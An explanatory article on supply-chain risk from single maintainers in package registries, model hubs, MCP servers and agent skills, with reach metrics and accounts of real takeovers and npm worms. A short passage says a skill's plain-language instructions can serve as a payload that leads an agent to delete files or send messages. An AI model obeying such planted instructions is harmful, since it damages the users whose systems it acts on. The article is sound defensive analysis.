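# Small-maintainer risk in open AI model hubs and agent tool registries

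## How package registries, model hubs and agent tool registries deliver other people's code

Small-maintainer risk is the risk of running software that one person or a very small team publishes and maintains. Nobody guarantees that such a publisher will keep a password safe, review every proposed change carefully or still maintain the software next year. The risk is old in ordinary software, because developers build most programs largely from free components written by strangers. It now extends to artificial intelligence, where individuals and small teams publish many of the trained models that others download and many of the add-ons for AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions such as running commands or editing files.

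Package registries, model hubs and agent tool registries are all public services. A package registry distributes packages, which are reusable pieces of code. The main ones here are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A model hub distributes trained models, and Hugging Face is by far the largest. Agent tool registries list MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent tools or data, and agent skills, which are bundles of written instructions. The newer services closely follow the older ones. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) described model registries as imitations of npm and PyPI, so this section begins with how a package is installed.

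### Installing a package

Suppose a developer wants Express, a popular framework for building web servers in JavaScript. She types `npm install express`. The npm client, a program on her machine, fetches the list of available versions from the registry and installs the one tagged "latest", normally the newest stable release. It also adds a line to `package.json`, the file that lists what her project needs. By default, that line allows the version she just installed or any later one with the same major version number. If a colleague sets up the project next month from that file alone, npm will install the newest release in that range, which may contain code that did not exist when she ran the command.

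Express needs other packages too. The client reads Express's list of dependencies, resolves each version range in the same way, then reads the lists of those packages, and continues until nothing is missing. A package installed only because another package needs it is called a transitive dependency. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019), a study of npm, reports that installing Express brought in 47 other packages that the developer had not chosen, while the core of Spring, a web framework for Java, brought in ten.

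npm can write a lock file, which records the exact version of every package in the dependency tree so that versions don't change between machines. But a security fix doesn't reach the project until someone regenerates the file, and Zimmermann and colleagues observed that developers often prefer up-to-date dependencies to having the same versions everywhere.

A package may also include an install script, a command for the client to run as soon as the files arrive, for instance to compile a component for that machine. The script has the permissions of whoever started the install, so it can read that person's files and open network connections. Some clients run these scripts by default and others don't. Similarly, when PyPI has no prebuilt file for the user's system, Python's installer, pip, has to run the package's own build code. Blocking scripts only delays the exposure, because JavaScript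 puts no barrier between packages once the finished program starts, and even the most obscure of the 47 has the same access to files and the network as the application.

### Who may publish

Anyone with an npm account can publish a package under an available name by running `npm publish` in a folder that contains a `package.json`. That user becomes the package's first maintainer and can release new versions and add other maintainers. At the time of the 2019 study, npm did not systematically vet uploads.

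Most open-source projects also keep their source code in a repository on a site such as GitHub, where outsiders propose changes and a few people approve them. The right to approve changes there is separate from the right to publish on npm, so a long-standing contributor may have no publishing rights. A maintainer can publish files that never appeared in the repository, and npm does not require a public repository at all. The code on GitHub may therefore differ from what the client installs. In July 2018 an attacker used an eslint-scope maintainer's npm credentials to release a version of the package whose install script tried to send local files to a remote server. The attacker did not need approval from anyone reviewing the source code. Because packages depend on other packages, anyone who can publish one package can get code into every project built on it. Researchers therefore measure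 maintainer reach, the number of packages that depend, directly or indirectly, on anything one maintainer can publish.

### Loading a model

Models on Hugging Face have names of the form Author/ModelName, where the first part is a namespace belonging to a user or an organisation. Each name refers to a repository in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use for source code. The repository holds the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), a configuration file, usually some documentation and sometimes Python code. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, a model package has everything a software package has, plus items such as weights, architecture, training data and accuracy figures. Users download the repository itself rather than a separate release, so anyone who can write to it can publish.

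A developer can load a model with one line of code. In Transformers, one of more than a dozen libraries that Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists as working with the site, she calls `from_pretrained` with the model's name. The library downloads the configuration, identifies the type of network it describes, downloads the weights and assembles the model. It uses the current contents of the repository's main branch unless the call names a revision. To fix the version, the developer can give a commit hash, which identifies the repository's exact contents. Some models also need code from their own repository, and setting `trust_remote_code=True` permits that code to run on the developer's machine. Some older weight formats can execute code during loading even without that setting.

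Models depend on one another because people train new models from existing ones, but no resolver fetches a tree of other models when someone downloads one. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen family had more than 460 open models and over 300,000 derivatives. A derivative usually contains an altered version of its parent's weights, so a later correction to the parent does not reach it unless somebody remakes the derivative from the corrected parent.

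*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traces how widely one model was reused. The model, lxyuan/distilbert-student, is a small classifier of sentiment in text and had over 655,000 downloads. The code of 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Hugging Face applications referred to it by name, and 24 other models were derived from it. All these references were still in place even though a security scanner had flagged the model's file format as able to run code on loading. The paper also looked for recurring patterns in code that used flagged models. None of the patterns it found included a check on where the model had come from.

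### Connecting an MCP server

The AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 as a standard way for models to use external tools. An MCP server might offer a tool for querying a database and a description of what it does. The client, the application that runs the model, adds that description to the text the model reads and then carries out whatever calls the model makes.

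The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview on 8 September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), stores metadata about software but not the software itself. A publisher proves control of a namespace, for example through a domain's DNS records, and then submits a description and one or more pointers to a package or remote server. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the whole registry in August 2026 and found that 73.1% of version records pointed to a package in a registry such as npm or PyPI, and 35.9% gave the address of a remote server. Some records had both.

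If the user picks a packaged server, the client fetches it from npm or PyPI through the sequence described above, transitive dependencies included. The program then runs on the user's machine with the user's credentials. A remote server requires no installation, and its operator can replace the software behind the address at any time without publishing a new version. The registry offers little means of detecting such a replacement, since none of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected contained the definitions of the server's tools. The records do show address changes. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had moved their remote endpoint to a different host under the same name. A harmless change of hosting provider would look the same in these data, so the 370 cannot be read as a count of attacks. They do show that an MCP server's name guarantees much less about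 what software the user gets than an npm version number does.

### Adding a skill

An agent skill is a folder whose central file, `SKILL.md`, contains instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts. A library supplies functions for a program to call, whereas a skill shapes how the agent selects and orders its own actions (Xiong and Zhang, 2026, *After the Party*). Even a skill with no executable code can lead to deleted files or sent messages, because the agent that reads it can do those things. An attacker can therefore use the instructions alone as a payload. A skill's possible effects depend on the permissions of the agent that loads it, so text that is harmless on one machine can be powerful on another.

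Skills reach users by several routes. ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, takes submissions from authors. On skills.sh, users install a skill by naming its GitHub owner and repository (`npx skills add owner/repo`), so anyone with write access to that repository can publish. SkillsMP collects skills from public GitHub repositories with at least two stars, without requiring authors to submit them. Many people copy the skill's folder directly. In *GitSkills* (2026), a dataset of skills on GitHub, 50.5% of the files were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the collection. A plain copy has no link back to its author, so it doesn't receive later updates, whether malicious or corrective.

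A person usually installs a skill, although some agents can search a registry and install skills themselves. Once a skill is installed, the agent decides when to use it. The agent has a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions when a request seems to match. If those instructions call for a package from npm, the agent installs it without a person having typed the package's name.

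| | Package (npm, PyPI) | Model (Hugging Face) | MCP server (official registry) | Agent skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | Any account, under a free name; later versions only by its maintainers | Any account, in its own namespace; organisation members with write access | Anyone who proves control of a namespace | Anyone with an account on the registry or on GitHub |
| What is delivered | Code, plus its dependencies | Weights, configuration, sometimes code | A pointer to a package or to a remote service | Instructions, sometimes scripts |
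| Are versions fixed? | Each release is; a range admits newer ones | Only if the user names a commit | Registry entries have versions; a remote service can change at any time | Numbered on ClawHub; Git installs usually take the current branch |
| Who chooses | A developer or coding agent picks the first package, the client picks the rest | Usually a developer, in code | A person connects the server, the model picks the tool | A person or agent installs it, the agent decides when to load it |

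### How large the registries are

npm is the biggest of these services. It had over 800,000 packages in February 2019, and an independent index counted about 5.2 million at the start of September 2025. PyPI's front page showed 941,507 projects and 1,142,468 users in late November 2026. In January of that year Maria (2026), in *Dispatch from PyPI Land*, writing as the registry's first support specialist, had given the number of projects as over 700,000, which implies growth of up to a third in ten months.

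Hugging Face hosted just over 60,000 models when Jiang and colleagues studied it. In its spring report, the company gave totals of more than two million public models and 13 million users for 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports 2.43 million models for January 2026 and 2.96 million for August.

Two counts from August 2026 put the official MCP registry at 21,643 servers (Kraishan) and 24,135 servers (Afsar, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, 2026). Unofficial directories are larger. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (October 2026) lists 45,340 entries at Baidu's MCP World and 30,136 at MCP Market. All these totals count listings, whether or not the software works. Afsar tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers from the official registry, all of them npm packages that run locally,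 and 37.5% never started.

Skill registries have grown fastest and are the hardest to measure. ClawHub had 33,399 listings in March 2026, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July, according to Xiong and Zhang. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills, found 73,193 at SkillsMP and 25,187 at skills.rest in January 2026, and *Agent Skills* (2026) recorded 40,285 at skills.sh on 5 February. These counts can't be added to get a total because several of the sites index the same GitHub repositories.

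### The long tail

Here, "long tail" means the set of projects with one or very few maintainers, however many people use them. A package with 100 million weekly downloads belongs to it if a single person publishes it, while a model maintained by a large company's research group does not, even if nobody ever downloads it. In business writing, the term instead refers to the many products that hardly anybody buys. Hugging Face has a long tail in that sense too. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of its models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads.

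The JavaScript package extract-files, a small utility that pulls file objects out of a larger data structure, fits the definition. The package index ecosyste.ms lists one maintainer, 19.2 million downloads in a month and a latest release more than three years old. A finished utility may need no further releases, so the age of the last one is not by itself a sign of neglect. But if someone found a flaw, only one account could publish the fix.

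Maintainers are hard to count because registries list accounts, not people. Two of a package's three accounts may belong to people who lost interest years ago. On a model hub, the Author in Author/ModelName can be a student or a department. For agent skills, the available figures are for listings per publisher, not maintainers per skill. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined 6,309 listings from SkillsMP and ClawHub, deliberately favoring moderately popular skills, and traced them to 2,392 publishers. The median publisher had one listing and the largest had 266. This is consistent with most publishers being occasional authors, though a single listing could have a team behind it.

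## How much depends on a few maintainers

Installing Express also installs 47 other packages, and each of them has at least one account that can publish its next version. The harm a thief could do with one of those accounts depends on its packages' positions in the dependency graph. Zimmermann and colleagues defined this idea precisely in their study of npm.

### Measuring reach

The package reach of a package p, written PR(p), is the set of other packages that depend on p, directly or indirectly. The maintainer reach MR(m) of a maintainer m is the union of PR(p) over every package p that m has the right to publish, so a package that depends on several of m's packages counts only once. The implicitly trusted maintainers of a package are all those who can publish at least one of its direct or indirect dependencies.

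Suppose a registry has six packages and three maintainers. Ana publishes `pad`, which adds spaces to text. Ben publishes `table`, which uses `pad`, and `report`, which uses `table`. Chloe publishes `invoice`, which uses `report`, and an unrelated pair, `clock` and `alarm`.

| Package | Maintainer | Depends directly on | PR(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pad` | Ana | – | `table`, `report`, `invoice` |
| `table` | Ben | `pad` | `report`, `invoice` |
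| `report` | Ben | `table` | `invoice` |
| `invoice` | Chloe | `report` | – |
| `clock` | Chloe | – | `alarm` |
| `alarm` | Chloe | `clock` | – |

Ana reaches three packages. Ben's packages reach two and one, but `invoice` appears in both sets, so his maintainer reach is two rather than three. Chloe publishes half the registry and reaches only `alarm`. Someone who installs `invoice` implicitly trusts Ana and Ben, and may never have heard of either. (The definition leaves out Chloe, whom that person chose to trust.)

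An attacker able to steal two accounts would want the pair with the largest combined reach. Zimmermann and colleagues look for such groups with a greedy search, which starts with the maintainer with the largest reach and then keeps adding whoever contributes the most packages not yet covered. Here the search starts with Ana. Ben has the second-largest reach, but Ana already reaches every package he does, so the search skips him and adds Chloe, who contributes `alarm`. Ana and Chloe together reach four of the six packages. They can publish the other two, `pad` and `clock`, themselves, so they could put code into all six.

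A registry the size of npm has too many possible groups of maintainers to check them all, and a greedy search may miss the group with the greatest reach. An attacker who picked that group may therefore be able to reach more than the search finds. However, reach only measures who could receive a bad release. A project with a lock file stays on its old version, and the registry may remove the release before most users update.

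### npm in 2018

The study's graph used npm metadata up to April 2018 and covered 676,539 packages, about 4.5 million dependency links and 199,327 maintainer accounts. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on fewer maintainers, about 20 on average, although 643 of them relied on more than a hundred.

Each of the top five packages by reach could affect between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or about a quarter of npm at the upper end. The number of maintainers who each reached more than 10,000 packages rose from 59 in 2015 to 391. Some of that rise reflects npm's growth, because the threshold stayed at 10,000. The greedy search found 20 accounts, about one in every 10,000, that together reached more than half of npm. Adding more accounts made little difference.

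In 2018, an attacker gained control of event-stream, a package with a reach of 5,466. At least 1,165 other packages had the same reach or more. Another attack that year involved eslint-scope, which is part of a tool that developers run while writing software. The standard definition of reach ignores such development dependencies. When Zimmermann and colleagues included them, eslint-scope reached more than 100,000 packages, and 347 other packages reached more.

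The paper gives about 80 trusted packages for the average package and an average reach of about 230. These can't both be averages over the same set of packages. Trusted packages and reach count the same pairs from opposite ends, so their averages over a whole registry must be equal (both are 7/6 in the six-package example). The figures are also eight years old, and npm has grown several times over since then.

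Newer reach figures are comparable only if they use the same counting method. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) counted only direct dependents, which would give Ana a reach of one instead of three. (This Zimmermann is a different person.) Direct counts are also easy to distort with fake packages that depend on one another. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (2025) identified 532 such fakes among the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents, and none among the top 1,000 by transitive dependents.

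### How many popular packages have one maintainer

In 2018 npm packages had 1.35 maintainers on average, and the 5,000 most popular had 2.83. These averages can hide many packages with only one maintainer. Josh Bressers (2025), who writes about open-source security, counted those packages using data from the index ecosyste.ms. About 13,000 npm packages had over a million downloads in the month he studied, and roughly half of those had a single maintainer. Across all of npm, he counted more than four million single-maintainer packages, run by about 900,000 people. That is over four packages each on average, so an attacker who takes over one of these accounts will often get several packages.

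Counts of maintainers for the most downloaded packages disagree. Bressers found ten packages with over a billion downloads in the month, and only one of them had a single maintainer. According to Commit's *State of npm Supply Chain Trust* (2026), seven of the ten most downloaded packages had a single maintainer. Ten packages are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a package's number of maintainers changes whenever somebody removes an old account. Commit, which produces trust scores for packages, also says that single-maintainer packages account for 47% of "all weekly npm traffic", but it calculated that figure from only the 100 packages it examined (7.2 billion of 15.15 billion downloads).

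*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) combines the reach of each PyPI package with a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on recent commits and issue activity in the package's source repository. It uses a February 2026 snapshot of 718,750 packages. When a package's score changes, its impact is that change multiplied by the number of packages affected, which is the size of PR(p) plus one for the package itself. In the example above, suppose all six packages start with a score of 10. If `pad` drops to 0, the loss counts four times, once for `pad` and once for each of the three packages it reaches. Doing the same for every package gives a total of 13 counts, so `pad` accounts for 4/13 of them, or 31%.

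On the real registry, 730 packages, or 0.1% of PyPI, account for about 80% of the modelled impact. The model counts a package again for each dependency it has, so this doesn't mean that 80% of PyPI depends on them. Tsakpinis and colleagues class 311 of the 730 (42.6%) as having a single maintainer. They infer this from GitHub, counting one maintainer if a repository is under a personal account and the organisation's members if it is under an organisation. This method can undercount, because several people may hold PyPI publishing rights for a personal project, or overcount, because an organisation with thirty members may have given those rights to only one of them.

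In both counts, which used different methods on different registries, between two fifths and a half of heavily used packages had a single maintainer. Some heavily used packages are also tiny. *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) classed 577 of 3,220 sampled packages as trivial, meaning at most 35 lines of fairly simple code, and 12.3% of the trivial ones had over a million downloads a month. A finished package that small hardly needs a team, but an attacker with the maintainer's login can replace its code with anything, so it can be as useful a target as a large one.

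### How small risks add up

Suppose that each trusted account has the same chance c of falling to an attacker in a given year, independently of the others. One account stays safe with probability 1 − c, and all n of them stay safe with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. The chance that at least one falls is therefore

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

If each maintainer account independently had a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromise among the 39 maintainers behind an average npm package in 2018 would be 1 − 0.999³⁹, or about 3.8%. For 100 accounts, it would be 9.5%. The 0.1% figure is an illustration, not a measured rate. At 1% per account, the chance for 39 accounts would be 32%.

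A finished program probably depends on more than 39 accounts. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) compared npm packages with GitHub repositories that use npm but are not packages themselves. It found that the repositories, many of which are applications, tend to have much larger dependency graphs.

As long as the yearly chance is small, it stays close to n times c, so halving the number of risky accounts roughly halves the risk. Zimmermann and colleagues applied this idea to vetting. They simulated training and checking the most influential maintainers first, then stopped counting them as a risk. Vetting about 140 maintainers halved the average number of trusted maintainers still counted as a risk, and vetting about 600 brought it below five. With c at 0.1%, vetting the first 140 would lower the yearly chance from 3.8% to about 1.9%. The simulation assumes that a vetted maintainer's account is never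 compromised, which no vetting process can guarantee.

The assumption of independence is weaker still. An attacker who controls one package can run code on the machines of people who install it, and some of those people are maintainers with publishing tokens. Netskope describes how Shai-Hulud 2.0, a self-spreading npm worm, harvested credentials and moved on to new npm accounts. If two accounts each have a 0.1% yearly chance of a successful direct attack, and the thefts are independent, the chance of an attacker stealing both in the same year is one in a million. If the first theft gives the attacker a 10% chance of getting the other account, the chance rises to about one in 5,000.

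Whether 3.8% is too high or too low depends on what the 0.1% includes. If it is an account's total yearly risk, and thefts come in bursts, then 3.8% is too high, because several of a project's dependencies are compromised together in a bad year and none are in most other years. If all 39 accounts were always stolen together or not at all, the yearly chance of losing any of them would be only 0.1%. If the 0.1% covers only direct attacks, 3.8% is too low, because a worm can start from any account on the registry and reach one of the 39 through software that the project has never used.

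### Models have few parents

On a model hub, the closest equivalent to a dependency graph is the family tree of models. Many Hugging Face models are fine-tunes, made by training an existing model further, and uploaders can declare the parent model on the new model's page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected these declarations for 1.86 million models. A fine-tune normally has one parent. Merges, which combine two or more models, are much less common.

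The trees are also shallow. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune. Their counts of longer chains imply that about 21% of those fine-tunes also had a grandparent and 6% a great-grandparent, although some lineages run to nearly 40 generations. The counts omit undeclared links, so the real trees must be somewhat larger. Still, a typical fine-tune descends from one or two earlier models, whereas the average npm package in 2018 relied on 79 others. A user might have to trust three accounts, belonging to the original developer, the fine-tuner and whoever converted the result into a smaller file. If c is 0.1%, the yearly risk from three accounts is 0.3%.

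That comparison covers only the models. The program that loads them uses libraries from PyPI, and it brings all of their maintainers along.

The owner of a parent model also has less power than the maintainer of a package, because a malicious change to the parent, like a correction, reaches only the derivatives that people make afterwards. Applications that load a model by name do receive later changes. For example, the GitHub repositories that refer to lxyuan/distilbert-student will load whatever that account uploads next, unless they name a commit. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) includes an attacker with a trusted maintainer's account among its threat scenarios. The study also found around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model hubs, and such an attacker could replace that code as well as the weights.

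### Who publishes the most downloaded models

Models published by companies accounted for 69% of Hugging Face downloads in the period up to 2022 but 37% in 2025, slightly less than models published by individual users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) calculated these shares from Hugging Face's own download logs for June 2020 to August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

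| Share of downloads by type of publisher | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Some individuals rank alongside the best-known companies in model downloads. Longpre and colleagues' all-time ranking counts only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, because automated systems keep downloading old models that nobody really uses. Google came first with 6.5% of downloads. Two personal accounts, Bingsu and lllyasviel, came third and fourth with 5.3% and 4.7%, ahead of Facebook and OpenAI. The most downloaded model was Bingsu's adetailer, a set of detectors that image-generation software uses to find faces and hands.

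These shares don't show who trained the original models, since many personal uploads are adapted from a company's work. That hardly matters for account theft, because whoever controls the account hosting the copy can replace the file, even if Google or Meta trained the original.

A few publishers of a newer kind, which convert other people's models into formats that run well on particular software or hardware, also account for a large share of downloads. They often quantize the models, storing the weights at lower precision so that the models fit into less memory. Quantized models grew from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, one of these publishers, had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most downloaded model developer. lmstudio-community and two similar publishers, comfy and mlx-community,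 together had over 22%.

These converters are probably the closest counterpart on a model hub to npm's high-reach maintainers. A single organisation account holds copies of models from many laboratories, and a user who trusts DeepSeek but downloads a converted copy must also trust the converter. Several people may share such an account, which would reduce the harm from losing one volunteer but give a thief more logins to try.

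Trust is concentrated differently on Hugging Face than on npm. Each Hugging Face user depends on few accounts, but some of those accounts serve an enormous number of users, and in many cases a single person owns the account.

### MCP servers and skills

Evidence on the publishers of agent tools is much more limited. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, carries an automated summary of a social-media post about a dataset of 973 MCP packages on npm, 71% of which reportedly had a single maintainer. That would be well above the share Bressers found among popular npm packages, as expected for a dataset that includes little-used ones. The figure should carry little weight until someone can check the data.

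*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) is a better source, but its evidence is less direct. To select established projects, the study started with 1,774 active repositories and excluded personal ones with fewer than five contributors, along with any project that was archived or had no open issues, fewer than 100 commits, or very few stars and forks. Only 473 (27%) remained. These figures don't show how many of the other 1,301 had a single maintainer, because a project could be excluded on any one of the criteria. They suggest, however, that most MCP servers don't have a sizeable, active team.

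Choosing popular servers may do little to reduce the risk. Kraishan tested a similar question by scanning the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. In a model that adjusted for code size and age, a server with about 2.7 times as many GitHub stars as another had only 22% lower odds of a high-severity finding. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because only 56% of the scanner's findings in a hand-checked sample were real.

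Anyone who installs an MCP server from npm or PyPI also trusts the maintainers of all its dependencies. Someone who connects five of these servers trusts all five groups of maintainers. The groups overlap, so the total number of maintainers is smaller than the sum of the groups, but adding servers can increase it and never reduces it.

Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers depend on an MCP software development kit (SDK), a library that implements the protocol. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) used this dependency to pick out genuine MCP servers from large listings. Because the dependency is so common, anyone who can publish a widely used SDK can reach a large share of all MCP servers. The official SDKs come from the protocol's own project, so the many servers that rely on one of them are not relying on a lone volunteer.

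Skills look far less concentrated, at least by number of listings. In the sample from SkillsMP and ClawHub, the largest publisher had only about 4% of the listings. Listing share is weak evidence of use, because a single skill may have more users than hundreds of others together. A dependency graph doesn't show a skill's reach either. Someone who steals the author's account can't send an update to people who merely copied the skill's folder. But if the skill's instructions tell the agent to install an npm package, those people depend on the package's maintainers as much as the skill's other users do.

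## How maintainer accounts are taken over

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages that nobody uses yet, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks in March 2026. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account doesn't have to find users, because the next release goes to everyone who installs the latest version. To publish a release, the attacker needs the maintainer's password, a session that is already logged in, or a publishing token, which is a secret string that lets a program publish in the maintainer's name.

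Attackers get a maintainer's credentials in four main ways. They lure the maintainer to a fake login page, put malware on the maintainer's computer, steal tokens from the service that builds and releases the software, or collect tokens left in public code.

### A phished login: chalk and debug

Josh Junon maintains chalk, which colours text in a terminal, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. In September 2025 he received an email from npmjs.help, an address that resembles npm's own. It was part of a broad phishing campaign that asked developers to update their two-factor login settings. Junon fell for it, and on 8 September the attackers put malicious code into at least 18 packages. Together these had over two billion weekly downloads, according to TechNadu's *18 Popular Packages Compromised*.

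A one-time code from a phone app doesn't stop this kind of phishing. The code works for anyone who enters it before it expires, so a fake page can immediately pass the password and code to the real site and log the attacker in as the maintainer.

The attackers' code tried to divert cryptocurrency payments. Researchers who spoke to Krebs on Security (2025) were surprised that the attackers had not tried something more damaging, since the same access could have let them distribute almost any code. The community dealt with the incident within hours, but AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that it affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido later published *We Got Lucky*, an article based on an interview with Junon.

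### Malware on the maintainer's computer: Axios

Axios is a library that JavaScript programs use to make web requests, with about 100 million downloads a week. Its maintainer, Jason Saayman, published an account of how attackers deceived him, which The Hacker News summarised. They posed as the founder of a real, well-known company and invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and channels full of plausible posts. Then they scheduled a video meeting. When he joined, he saw an error message about something on his system being out of date. The "update" he installed was a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the machine.

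The attackers used the npm credentials from the maintainer's computer to publish two malicious versions of Axios on 31 March 2026, which installed a trojan on users' machines. The versions stayed online for about three hours, according to CPO Magazine.

Several other maintainers reported being targeted in similar ways to Saayman, including the creators of Lodash and dotenv, two very widely used packages. Pelle Wessman, who helps maintain the testing tool mocha, accepted an invitation to record a podcast. The recording site showed him a technical error and offered an app to fix it. When he refused to run the app, the attackers asked him to type a command instead. He refused again, and they deleted the conversation.

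Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security company Socket, said attackers usually spend weeks building rapport before the fake call. He argued that two-factor login makes no difference once the malware is running, because the attacker can steal tokens and browser sessions that are already authenticated. These attacks take far more effort per victim than a mass email, but the effort is worthwhile if the victim can publish code that is downloaded 100 million times a week.

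### A token from the build service: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets applications call models from many AI companies through one interface. It is an ordinary PyPI package, but so many AI applications use it that an attack on it also affects AI developers.

Many projects use a build service, which runs tests and publishes releases automatically. The service holds the credentials it needs, and a tool that runs in the same job may be able to read them. One of LiteLLM's build tools was Trivy, a free scanner for known software security flaws. On 19 March 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy. PyPI attributes the LiteLLM attack to a token exposed by that release.

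The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and a second followed soon afterwards, according to *Security Townhall Updates* by LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026). The malware in the first version ran only when a program loaded a particular part of LiteLLM, while the malware in the second ran whenever anyone started Python on the machine. Both versions collected credentials and files and sent them to the attackers. PyPI reports that it quarantined the package, blocking further installs, about two and a half hours after the upload.

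Exactly how the token leaked is less certain. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, written during the investigation, treats a leak through Trivy as a working hypothesis. The company checked a sample of LiteLLM's build logs from the days before the attack and found that every run had installed a clean version of the scanner. A developer or another job could still have downloaded the malicious version. PyPI's explanation deserves more weight because its report came later, after its staff had worked with the maintainers. However, the report doesn't identify the machine that leaked the token.

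The build job that used Trivy had access to more than 230 secrets, including PyPI publishing credentials, keys for cloud services and many AI companies' models, and a Hugging Face token. Boost Security listed the secrets an attacker could have taken, but the attacker may have taken fewer.

TeamPCP also controlled the GitHub account of Krrish Dholakia, LiteLLM's chief executive, and used it to hide the attack. A researcher posted a public warning at 11:48, and an hour later the attackers closed it from Dholakia's account. Other accounts filled the discussion with spam such as "Thanks, that helped!", which made up 293 of the 334 comments. Many of the 123 accounts that posted the spam had belonged to developers for years, and Boost Security infers that the attackers had stolen those as well. Starting shortly before 13:00, a script made 70 of the company's private repositories public in just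 over three minutes. They included code for customers' live systems and a private key for creating licences.

The theft of one package's credentials also exposed customers' code and gave the attackers a way to silence the people reporting the attack. A project with several maintainers might have had someone else who could reopen the warning.

### How one theft leads to hundreds

The attackers in these three cases chose their victims. A worm needs no such choice, because it copies itself to new packages automatically. The sequence has four steps:

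1. A developer or build service installs an infected package, and the malicious code runs.
2. The code searches the machine for credentials, including npm publishing tokens.
3. If it finds a usable token, it adds itself to other packages that the token's owner can publish and releases new versions.
4. Other people install those versions, and the sequence starts again on their machines.

Let n be the number of machines that install infected packages from one stolen account before the registry removes them. Let p be the share of those machines that hold a usable token for an account the worm hasn't yet reached. On average, each stolen account then leads to

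R = n × p

more stolen accounts, assuming no two machines yield the same one. If 2,000 machines install the packages and 0.1% of them hold such a token, R is 2. The number of newly stolen accounts doubles at each round, from one to 1,024 after ten rounds. If the registry removes the packages sooner and only 1,000 machines install them, R is 1 and the worm no longer grows on average. Below 1 it dies out.

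These numbers are illustrative, and a single average hides large differences between accounts. A compromised maintainer may infect nobody or thousands of machines, depending on how popular their package is. An outbreak that has nearly ended can therefore start again if the maintainer of one popular package installs an infected one.

Shai-Hulud, the first large worm of this kind on npm, began spreading on 14 September 2025, six days after the attack on chalk and debug. It used each stolen token to infect up to 20 of the most popular packages that the token could publish. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that by 16 September it had reached at least 187 packages, including 25 that belonged to the security company CrowdStrike. The worm also posted the credentials it found to public GitHub repositories, where anyone could copy them. An attack on the development toolkit nx in late August had published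 stolen secrets in the same way but had not spread by itself.

A second wave of Shai-Hulud hit packages from the software companies PostHog, Postman and Zapier in November. On 20 March 2026, less than a day after the Trivy attack, the same group released another worm on npm, which Eriksen (2026) described as new in *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise*. In May, people who claimed a connection with TeamPCP published Shai-Hulud's source code and invited others to adapt it, so attackers no longer need to know how to write a worm to release one.

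### ChainDrop and its disputed size

The ChainDrop worm, a descendant of Shai-Hulud, began on 4 August 2026 with the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains the data-storage library keyv. Keyv alone had over 150 million weekly downloads. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reconstructs the attack for the security company StepSecurity. The attackers added malicious files to Wray's source code and triggered his projects' normal release process, which published 11 infected packages. These releases carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of the source code and build process that produced a file. The attestations accurately identified source code that the attackers had already altered.

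The worm then used credentials from infected machines to publish malicious versions of 433 other packages in under four hours. Many belonged to companies with no connection to Wray. Microsoft also found that the worm could use stolen GitHub credentials to add files to source repositories, so that opening a project in a common code editor or AI coding tool would start the malware again.

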